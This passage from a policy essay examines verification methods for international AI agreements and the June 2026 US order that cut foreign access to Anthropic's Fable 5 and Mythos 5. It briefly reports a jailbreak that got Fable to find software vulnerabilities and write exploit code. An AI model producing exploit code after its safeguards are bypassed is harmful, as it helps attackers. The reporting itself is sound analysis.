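These cases show that the trade-off has prevented agreements and that better inspection methods can sometimes overcome it, but not how often it is decisive. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this measures the size of the races, not how much the trade-off contributed to them. They also judge its severity largely from what officials said, and officials can cite secrecy when they have other reasons to object, as the Soviet generals did. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. Her 2026 book argues that uncertainty from events such as a change of leader can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman,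 "Enemies in Agreement"*.

### What inspectors could learn about AI

AI resembles the interwar aircraft factory more than the battleship, because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. A data centre can serve commercial customers and train a military model on the same day, and it looks the same from outside. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the general difficulty of curbing costly military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses of the same technology. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what it is computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that unilateral methods are of limited use for checking rules on computation. A limit on training would therefore need states to accept inspection, and their willingness would depend on how much it would reveal.

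The most valuable things a state could lose through inspection are its model weights and methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes that developers declare their model weights, training code and data to a verification system. A rival that copied the weights would save the cost of training, and one that learned the methods could use them in its own next model. Methods are also harder to protect from human inspectors, who can remember an idea but could not memorise a file of weights.

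The locations of data centres are less sensitive. An enemy could use them to choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk.

Military uses are a more serious problem. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will run secret work on AI chips, and that a future treaty might have to cover it. Even if inspectors never saw the work, a full record of each chip's use could show how much computing the armed forces used, and when. A sudden increase might reveal preparations for an operation. Tests of a military model could also expose its weaknesses, such as inputs that make it fail, and an enemy could exploit them in battle.

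Coe and Vaynman's comparison of two nuclear bans suggests that some AI rules would be easier to inspect than others. Inspectors can check a ban on producing fissile material at a few large plants, but they might have to enter many military bases to check a ban on building it into weapons. Counting AI chips is more like the first task, and checking what the chips do is more like the second.

A state that leads in AI mainly fears losing secrets. Its rival has more to learn from equal inspections, so the leader may lose ground even if both sides are safer, and a government concerned with relative gains may refuse for that reason alone. A state that is behind may be more afraid of revealing how far behind it is. If a count of China's advanced chips came out well below American estimates, Washington might conclude that its export controls were working, tighten them and offer fewer concessions.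 The evidence for this second fear comes from Britain in the 1930s, however, and applying it to China is conjecture.

This difference affects which technical remedies can help. Encryption can protect a leader's weights while a test runs on them, but it cannot conceal a follower's shortage of chips if the treaty requires inspectors to count them. The follower's only reassurance is that foreign intelligence agencies may already have a good estimate, in which case an honest count reveals little.

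The theory does not predict America's present behaviour very well. During the Cold War, American officials believed that their open society put them at a disadvantage against a secretive rival, so they favoured inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted. By the same reasoning, the United States should now want inspectors in Chinese data centres more than China wants them in American ones. Instead, the United States has been the more outspoken opponent of international oversight. This could be because it leads in AI and has more secrets to lose, or because exposure to inspectors was never its main objection.

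### How to check a rule while revealing little

The missile sensor of 1987 revealed one fact and hid everything else. Researchers hope to develop similarly limited checks for AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language account of Scher and Thiergart's work, lists three things governments would need to know: where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. Suppose two states agree to limit the amount of computation used in any training run.

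**Chip accounting** comes first, because a state could break the rule at a site that inspectors did not know about. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, since few companies can make advanced chips. Inspectors would check the location and owner of each chip in a random sample. Alternatively, a chip could report its own position by exchanging signals with servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second would prove that the chip was less than 150 kilometres from the server. The inspecting state would learn only the general area. But each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

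**Data-centre monitoring** checks whether the operator has declared all the work done at a known site. Meters record how much power the chips draw. If the chips draw more than the declared jobs need, or if those jobs run suspiciously slowly, the operator may also be running undeclared jobs. The inspecting state learns how busy the chips were without seeing any code.

Meters are imprecise, though. In the earlier example of a site with 10,000 chips, a forbidden run would take up only about 3 per cent of the site's work in a year, so a small measurement error could hide it. Baker and colleagues accept that such sensors suit only rules that tolerate sizeable errors.

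Scher and Thiergart describe another option that makes forbidden training impractical instead of trying to detect it. Engineers would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still run a model to answer users' questions, which requires little outside traffic, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need to examine the cabling but not the code.

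**Workload checks** test whether the chips did the work that was declared. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, proposes a neutral data centre for this purpose, and Baker and colleagues describe how two rivals could secure one and rerun samples of the work there. Combined, the two proposals would work roughly as follows.

1. During training, the developer saves its model at intervals and hands over a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy. The fingerprint is a short code that identifies the data without revealing it.
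2. The developer later brings the saved copies and training records to the neutral site. The inspecting state supplies and operates the computers there. The inspected state controls the room around them, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave.
3. Software compares the records with the fingerprints, so that the developer cannot substitute a harmless run.
4. The computers repeat randomly chosen stretches of training and check that each one leads from one saved copy to approximately the next.
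5. Only a result such as "pass" or "fail" leaves the building.

A thousand such results would fit into 125 bytes, far too little to steal a model's weights. The inspecting state can also protect its own secrets. Harack gives the example of a test for knowledge of biological weapons, which may itself contain dangerous information. A developer that saw the questions in advance could also train its model to pass the test. The remaining difficulty is that a developer might forge records of training that never took place, and researchers do not yet have complete tests for this.

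**Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees**, or flexHEGs, are a proposal to put a second processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. The second processor would compare the chip's activity with the declared job and report whether they match, so no foreign inspector would need to see the code or the model.

Baker and colleagues combine technical and human methods into six largely independent "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check a rule without the others:

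- security features built into AI chips
- network taps that copy samples of the data passing between chips
- sensors such as power meters, combined with repeated samples of the work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence gathering

The human layers of verification, such as whistleblowing and interviews, work because many people help build a frontier model. Google DeepMind named 1,254 contributors to Gemini, any of whom might report a violation. But a state could assign a secret project to a small and loyal team, and as AI automates more of the research, fewer people will know what happened. Engineers might also reveal their employer's methods in interviews, so Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the questions to an agreed list.

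### What works now and what needs research

| Method | What exists | What is missing | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Inspectors and cameras | Access to the sites | Could start immediately (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Private testing of commercial models | A pilot by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic | Protection against an attack by a major power | Could run at scale today (Harack) |
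| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Precedents in other fields | Evidence that they work against a determined state | Little preparation (Baker and colleagues) |
| FlexHEGs | Commercial security chips and designs | A version that rival states trust | Under two years to design and test one version, then fitting it to existing chips (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Rules on all data-centre computation | Separate components | Neutral data centres, secure sensors, tests for forged records | Not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |
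| Rules on AI weapons | Very limited methods | A way to inspect secret mobile devices | Still limited after five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |

The longer estimates depend on work that may hardly have begun. In April 2026, Harack was still calling for serious efforts to start, and a five-year estimate counted from then would run to 2031. Baker and colleagues found grants of $4.1 million for flexHEG research in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025. Putting verification in place could cost far more. If existing chips prove too insecure to verify their own work, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

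The claim that detection requires harmful disclosure is therefore too strong in general, but it is close to true for strict limits on training in 2026, because verifying compliance would still depend on inspectors, interviews and spies.

A narrower commitment, such as letting an outside body evaluate a commercial model, already seems possible with little exposure. The leaders' call of September 2026 asked for this kind of evaluation. Harack, who made this assessment, advocates the technology, but the pilot supports him. Like Scher and Thiergart, he doubts that the sealed areas on current chips could protect state secrets from a major power. A government can reasonably cite that doubt to keep outsiders away from its military models, but the argument has less force for a chatbot already on sale to the public.

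### Why states may distrust the devices

Even a finished verification device would have to satisfy two suspicious governments. The inspected state may fear that a foreign sensor in its data centre could also be used for spying or sabotage. The inspecting state may fear that its rival has altered the sensor to falsely report compliance. Both have grounds for suspicion. In *Part III* of a series on flexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie (2025) recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Baker and colleagues report 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024 alone.

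Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the device together and require a justification for every choice, which would make it harder to hide a weakness. If they could not cooperate that closely, each bloc could build its own security processor, and the device would lock unless both processors gave the same output. A backdoor in one would be useless without a matching one in the other. In their illustration, this redundancy might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 to 10 per cent.

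Both sides would also have to watch the factories and take finished devices apart. If inspectors examined one device in every thousand, and a state had tampered with 1,000 of them, the chance of selecting at least one tampered device would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Inspecting at that rate would protect well against a large secret training project but poorly against theft, since a spy who wants to extract a model may need only one compromised device. The enclosure is another weak point, because engineers cannot prove that a physical shell is tamper-proof as reliably as they can sometimes prove that software is correct.

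Governments could instead give inspections to a neutral agency like the one Norway's prime minister has proposed. Coe and Vaynman agree that a trusted third party would remove the trade-off in principle, because it could see everything and report only whether a state had complied. But the UN inspectors in Iraq were supposed to be such a party, and the CIA reportedly used them to spy. An AI agency would have to persuade both Beijing and Washington that none of its staff worked for the other side.

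Some devices would reveal very little about the inspected state but could give its rival power over its data centres. A flexHEG could enforce a rule as well as check it, by refusing to run the chip without a current licence. If the rival controlled the licences, it could shut the data centres down. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a deliberate flaw in the licensing system might let one bloc restrict the other's chips. Baker and colleagues describe a safer arrangement in which the inspected state issues its own licences and the other side can only watch it do so. The rival could not use the licences to stop a violation and would have to respond by other means, but the inspected state would not need foreign permission to run its own computers.

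## Why access to another country's model leaves a state dependent

A government that uses a frontier model through a foreign provider can lose access if the provider's government orders the service to stop. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls such access "a privilege granted by the producing state". The risk is similar to that of an inspection device that lets a rival shut down a country's data centres, which few governments would accept.

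In June 2026 the United States used export controls to withdraw foreign access to American AI models for the first time. It ordered the developer Anthropic to deny its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to all foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. Many politicians abroad concluded that their countries needed AI of their own. Whether they were right depends on how likely and how harmful another cut-off would be, and on whether something cheaper than a national model would protect against it.

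### What a provider can do to its users

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for general use, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations working on cyber defence. The history of these two models illustrates most of what a provider, or the government over it, can do to a foreign user:

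- Cut off the service. Anthropic withdrew both models within hours of receiving the American order.
- Degrade it. Fable came back with a stricter classifier that, Anthropic acknowledges, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.
- Forbid uses. Anthropic and the US Defense Department had a dispute over the use of frontier models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts. A company willing to argue with its own country's armed forces could also refuse a foreign defence ministry.
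- Change the model. When Fable's new classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The user gets a notice, but a ministry that tested Fable before adopting it may still receive some answers from a system it never tested.
- Observe queries. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of Fable customers' data so that it can study attempts to get round the safeguards, as it explains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It has also promised to notify the US government of significant misuse. This does not mean that American officials read a foreign ministry's queries, but the ministry would be leaving a record on an American company's systems of, for example, which of its own networks it had checked for weaknesses.
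- Reserve better versions. Foreign diplomats complained that Project Glasswing, the programme that gave organisations early access to Mythos, at first admitted only American participants, according to Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*. By the NATO summit in Ankara in July, Washington was deciding which allies could use the models most capable of cyberattacks, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, reports.

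A provider may have good reasons to restrict or monitor the use of its model. Stricter classifiers make attacks harder, and stored queries help the company find attackers. But the provider decides how to weigh those reasons against the needs of the state using its model.

### Trade dependence and chokepoints

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that a country has influence over a trading partner if it can interrupt their trade. The influence grows with the partner's gains from the trade and with the time and expense of replacing it. His main example was Nazi Germany's trade with the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe. Germany bought a large share of their exports, but those countries made up a small share of Germany's trade, so an interruption would have hurt them far more. On this theory, a more useful model makes its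 foreign users more dependent, even if nobody intends it to.

Hirschman was mainly concerned with pairs of countries. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman study networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can deny others access to the network (the "chokepoint effect") and collect the information passing through it (the "panopticon effect"). SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments, illustrates both. American agencies searched its records for terrorist financing after 2001, and in 2012 it disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

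Frontier AI also has hubs, since a few companies in two countries run most of the leading models. A government's power to observe queries resembles the panopticon effect, and the other five powers resemble the chokepoint effect.

But an AI model's value depends little on who else uses it. A bank that leaves SWIFT loses contact with other banks, whereas a ministry that loses access to one model can put the same questions to another. The producer state's power therefore depends on how much better its models are than its customers' alternatives. Stanford FSI treats the size of this gap as the main uncertainty for national strategies. If a few companies pull far ahead, Washington gains leverage over everyone who needs the best models, but it has much less if open-weight models stay competitive for most purposes.

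### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Three days later, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter ordering it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether abroad or in the United States, and threatening criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models, including Americans'. Its older models stayed available.

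Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak (a way around Fable's safeguards). They had used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

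Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. These were the company's own tests, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. The government may have had other motives. It was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the company's exclusion from Pentagon work, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export control. Users in Canada or Germany lost service whatever the motive, but the motive matters for predicting the next cut-off, because a government that acts only on serious technical evidence is easier to plan around than one that might be punishing a company.

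The legal basis was unusual. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on two provisions. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Another, in the export regulations, lets the department send a company an "is informed" letter saying that it needs a licence because military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might obtain an item. Such letters take effect immediately and without public consultation. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk from particular countries but restricted nationals of every country except the United States.

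It also treated remote use of a model as an export. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software from abroad was not an export if the user received no underlying technology or source code. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a stretch to say that Anthropic has released the technology. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on large numbers of such answers, a practice called distillation.

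Doubts about the order's legality did not quickly restore access. Four Members of Congress (2026) wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asking what criteria he would use to lift the requirement and who in the administration would decide. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. A single department could thus withdraw a model worldwide in an evening, and people were still questioning the decision a week later.

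On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic restored the model to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. But Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos for its other domestic and foreign partners.

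In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It also promised government testers earlier access to new models and substantial computing power. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for reimposing it and provided no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

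### How allies reacted

Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" (Fortune, 2026). He wanted Canada to build and diversify. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable (Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026). The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls a country's infrastructure can unplug it. Politicians across the political spectrum demanded AI sovereignty, from Gabriel Attal in France to Geert Wilders in the Netherlands (AI Frontiers, *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, 2026).

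Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few institutions could have come to rely on it. Axios reported that the loss stunted allies' cyber capabilities, but most of the alarm was about what Washington had shown it could do. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europeans had always known of their dependence "but never really felt" it. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a step towards normalising cut-offs of foreign services.

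Officials and experts drew different lessons. According to The Decoder, the European Commission said such measures must "not be discriminatory". This was as much a complaint about how Washington used its power as a demand for independence. Some European researchers wanted large joint investments in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

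The movement for AI sovereignty began before the order. The Commission had published its plan for European cloud services, chips and AI nine days earlier, on 3 June. Kerry counts about 135 government-funded sovereign AI projects in 46 countries as of 2026, and many of them must have begun before the summer. The cut-off gave their supporters a concrete example.

### Why a promise of access is hard to believe

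A US promise not to withhold access again would face the same commitment problem that makes a state wary of inspectors. When two governments agree on access, both expect to gain. Later, the discovery of a dangerous flaw, a trade dispute or a new president may give the producer state more to gain by withholding the model than by keeping its word. The user state can protest but has no authority over the US Commerce Department. If it foresees this, it will discount the promise from the start. The problem long predates AI. The United States cancelled the Skybolt missile it had promised Britain, and Europe had a similar concern about relying on the American-controlled GPS.

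American policy statements in the months before the order gave no useful warning of it. In February, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a summit in New Delhi that the United States would help partners achieve strategic autonomy. An executive order of 2 June disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Ten days later, Anthropic needed a licence to serve a customer in Delhi or Toronto. Neither statement promised foreigners uninterrupted service, so Washington did not strictly break its word, but a government that relied on these statements would have been badly misled.

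A promise from Anthropic to maintain access would not have helped, because the company obeyed the order even though it disagreed and wanted to keep serving its customers. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy. Microsoft's pledge to fight suspension orders in court goes further than most, but a lawsuit would take longer than the 90 minutes in this case.

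A producer state may withdraw access in good faith. A model already in use may turn out to help criminals attack hospitals, and a government that had promised never to withdraw it would have to break the promise or tolerate the attacks. Anthropic itself says governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided they follow a transparent and fair process set out in law. An unconditional guarantee of access would therefore be hard to believe and unwise to give. The United States could more plausibly promise advance notice in ordinary cases, published criteria for a cut-off, or continued use of older models while it investigates a new one.

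### When a weaker domestic model is the better choice

An example with invented numbers shows how much the risk of a cut-off has to matter before a state should prefer a worse model of its own. Suppose access to a foreign frontier model is worth 100 a year, and a domestic substitute is worth 50 a year after its costs. A cut-off costs the state 400 in the year it happens, counting both the lost service and the disruption to everything that relies on it. If the probability of a cut-off in any year is p, foreign access is worth 100 − 400p on average. The domestic model is better when

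50 > 100 − 400p

or when p is above 12.5 per cent. A state could sensibly choose a model worth half as much even if it expected the foreign service to continue in six years out of seven.

A third option is to use the foreign model and prepare a fallback, for example by keeping an older open-weight model on domestic machines and having staff practise switching to it. Suppose this costs 10 a year and reduces the loss from a cut-off to 100. Foreign access with the fallback is then worth 90 − 100p, and the domestic model is better only if p is above 40 per cent.

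| Yearly risk of a cut-off | Foreign access alone | Foreign access with fallback | Domestic substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92 | 88 | 50 |
| 10% | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| 20% | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| 50% | −100 | 40 | 50 |

The fallback is worth having once the risk of a cut-off exceeds 3.3 per cent, since 90 − 100p is then more than 100 − 400p. If the risk is between 3.3 and 40 per cent, the best choice is to keep using the foreign model and have the fallback ready. So a serious risk of a cut-off does not by itself show that a state needs a national frontier model.

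The result depends heavily on the loss of 400. If access is worth 100 a year, 18 days of it are worth about 5, so the disruption would have to do damage worth about 80 times the missing service. That might be true for a cyber defence centre that lost its only capable model during an attack, but most users in June could go back to the model they had been using the week before. Woodward and Rogoyski take the danger seriously but call it prospective, because basic security failings account for most successful intrusions. The loss could grow as governments adopt the technology. Two British government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities by October, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

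The average yearly risk of losing access can also understate the danger for defence ministries. A producer state is most likely to cut off a foreign army during a quarrel or a war it disapproves of, which may be when the army most needs the model. If the risk is 5 per cent in peacetime but 50 per cent in a crisis, a defence ministry should plan for the crisis figure, although a tax office using the same model can reasonably plan for the average.

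Dependence can harm a state even if its access is never cut off. Suppose Washington demands a trade concession, and the user state believes there is a 25 per cent chance that it will lose access if it refuses. Without a fallback, it would give up as much as 100 to keep access, which is a quarter of the 400 it might lose. With the fallback, it would give up at most 25. If it concedes, no cut-off occurs, so a count of past cut-offs would make the supplier look more reliable than it is.

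Accounts of the June episode describe American demands on Anthropic but none on foreign governments, so this is possible but not an established practice. The effect on companies is easier to see. After a government request, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to approved customers. Spencer Fane argues that the treatment of Anthropic makes such voluntary arrangements coercive in practice. By July, the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both developers, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

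### What might limit the power to cut off

A customer that lost Fable could have turned to OpenAI, and the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other developers. Having two suppliers helps a great deal if their risks are independent. If each has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that both fail that year is 1 per cent, which in the example above is too low for even a fallback to be worth its cost. But if both are American, the US government can cut off both, and the risk of losing them at the same time may stay close to 10 per cent.

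Using a supplier in another country reduces that shared risk. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does and that American export controls cannot reach them. But an American ally would also depend on Beijing if it used a Chinese company's service, and Washington might gain a new reason to restrict its access to American models. Downloading open weights would avoid the dependence on Beijing but might still give Washington that reason.

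**Mutual dependence.** A state that controls something the United States needs could deter it from cutting off access to American models. Stanford FSI mentions critical minerals, cheap energy for data centres, a large market and valuable local data. South Korea has more direct leverage because its factories make some of the chips on which American models run. In Hirschman's terms, it would no longer be clear which side an interruption would hurt more.

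A halt to chip exports would take effect more slowly than a cut-off of model access, though. Anthropic's users lost service the same evening, but if South Korea stopped exporting chips, American data centres would keep running on the ones they already had. The halt would mainly affect expansion, and it would hurt South Korean companies straight away. Stanford FSI also warns that such leverage may work only once, because the other side will then look for different suppliers. The threat is probably more useful for deterring a long cut-off than for ending a short one.

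**Local hosting.** Processing data at home and holding its encryption keys can protect the data, but neither would have kept Fable running. The American order applied to foreign nationals anywhere and covered transfers within a country as well as exports. Anthropic also had to restore Fable on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so customers using it through those companies' European data centres would have lost access too.

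A state would be much safer if its own staff ran a copy of the weights on machines they operated, but it would first have to obtain that copy. A developer of closed models has strong commercial reasons not to hand over its main asset, and Rozenshtein thinks export control law applies most clearly to weights. The legal argument that remote use is not an export therefore does not protect the most secure arrangement, in which a state holds its own copy.

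Anthropic wanted to recover the customers and revenue it had lost, and the administration had reason to worry that a long ban would shake confidence in American AI. The ban also undermined the government's programme to export American AI systems. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, expects the ban to cause lasting distrust, as those revelations did. CEPA argues that the ban hurt cyber defenders and helped Chinese competitors.

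These losses may explain why the cut-off ended after 18 days, but they did not prevent it. The people who made the decision did not lose the revenue. Much of the pressure to reverse it came from Americans who had also lost access to the model, including a company that sued and members of Congress. They lost access only because Anthropic could not tell users apart by nationality. If providers learn to do that, Washington could cut off one country without cutting off Americans, and the lost revenue from a small country would be minor. Government customers are especially exposed, since a provider already knows which accounts belong to a foreign ministry. Later orders could therefore be more selective than the June order and do less harm to the United States.

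### Assured access in return for safety commitments

A producer state could try to use this dependence to negotiate an agreement. Stanford FSI suggests offering assured access in exchange for safety commitments. User states would get a more reliable supply, and the United States would get partners that, for instance, protect the models from theft and report dangerous incidents. The idea comes from a workshop that Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace held on 17 June 2026, while Fable was offline.

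Participants saw three obstacles to the bargain. First, many countries do not regard the United States as a credible long-term partner, and without trust an assurance matters less than what each side could do to the other. That judgement may have been harsher than usual because it came five days into the cut-off, but the terms on which Lutnick restored access gave little reason to revise it. Second, the bargain looks most workable for countries that have something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. Countries without such assets most need a binding promise but are least able to enforce one. Third, commitments about catastrophic risk appeal little to governments that are more worried about development and jobs.

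The user state's commitments are also harder to reverse than the producer state's. A user state might pass a law, open its data centres to inspectors and give up some foreign suppliers, all of which would take years to undo, while the producer state could cut off access to the model within hours. A sensible user state would therefore want to exchange commitments in stages, or to obtain benefits it could keep, such as trained staff and computing equipment on its own territory.

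A guarantee of notice before losing access would help a state even if it did not trust the United States to provide access forever. In the earlier example, if notice gave the state time to prepare and halved its loss to 200, the risk of losing access at which it should prefer the domestic model would rise from 12.5 to 25 per cent. Washington could keep an exception for emergencies, but the guarantee would offer little protection if officials could call anything an emergency. The criteria that the members of Congress requested from Lutnick would matter to foreign governments for the same reason.

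Britain's experience is the closest there is to a test of trading help with safety for access. Its AI Security Institute examines American models before release, which benefits both Britain and the developers. The Trump administration nevertheless asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop sharing unreleased models with it, then reversed that decision in October 2026, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was confident that testing would continue, but told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reports. Although Britain is a close ally with a valuable service to offer and could win back its access by lobbying, it had not been able to count on keeping that access.

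The closest thing to a wider bargain is Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains that the Trump administration launched in 2025. It mainly asks members to keep technology away from rivals, not to test models for dangerous behaviour. The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), but does not guarantee that access. One of the planned working groups, on adopting AI in important sectors, could eventually agree on a firmer commitment.

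Countries kept joining Pax Silica after the June cut-off. Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands were among the new signatories on 25 June, when Fable was still unavailable, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). They had presumably decided earlier, and they may care more about minerals and chips than about access to AI models. Still, they went ahead with closer ties to the supplier just after seeing how dependence could harm them. The United Arab Emirates, which joined at the start of the year, has gone further and plans a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi with the United States, as The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reports. Hosting so much American computing capacity would give it more bargaining power than most members have.

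Signing the declaration guarantees a state little. Singapore signed it in the same month that the new American licensing rule for AI chips began to cover the country. The rule exempts American companies, so a Singaporean firm may find it easier to rent new chips from an American operator than to import its own.

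## Nuclear and satellite precedents for choosing independence

Long before AI, governments had to decide whether to admit a rival's inspectors or rely on an ally's technology. The nuclear cases are especially useful because many of the private papers are now open, so historians can compare what Attlee or Khrushchev said publicly with what they told their colleagues. For the AI refusals of 2025 and 2026, little is available except public statements.

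### Two Soviet refusals of inspection

On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity and inspect the rest, and no great power could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up only after the system was working, according to Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

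The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with his own proposal. That July he objected that the plan would violate national sovereignty and insisted on keeping the veto, according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. In October the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly.

Stalin's cables suggest that inspection was not the main obstacle. That November, Molotov proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed, according to the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. In August 1945, Stalin had also started a crash programme to build the bomb, and Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would not have given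 it up. Ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented adoption, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

The transparency-security trade-off explains little about the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan in 1946, because inspectors would mainly have exposed a weapons programme that Stalin intended to finish. The order of the plan's steps also favoured the United States, which would still have had its bombs if the plan had collapsed halfway.

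Open Skies is a better example of the trade-off. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete plans of their military establishments and photograph each other's territory from the air. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, recorded Nikita Khrushchev saying that evening that the exchange would only help each side's intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had. Because Khrushchev said this in private, it is stronger evidence of a security motive than a speech would be.

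The Americans had mixed motives too. Boulden (1990), in *Open Skies*, explains that the experts behind the proposal wanted to test whether the Soviet Union was serious about disarmament, so that the United States could build up its forces if it was not. Soviet leaders publicly objected that the plan reduced no weapons and left out American bases abroad. Premier Nikolai Bulganin added that both countries were large enough to hide anything from a camera, which is hard to reconcile with Khrushchev's complaint about espionage.

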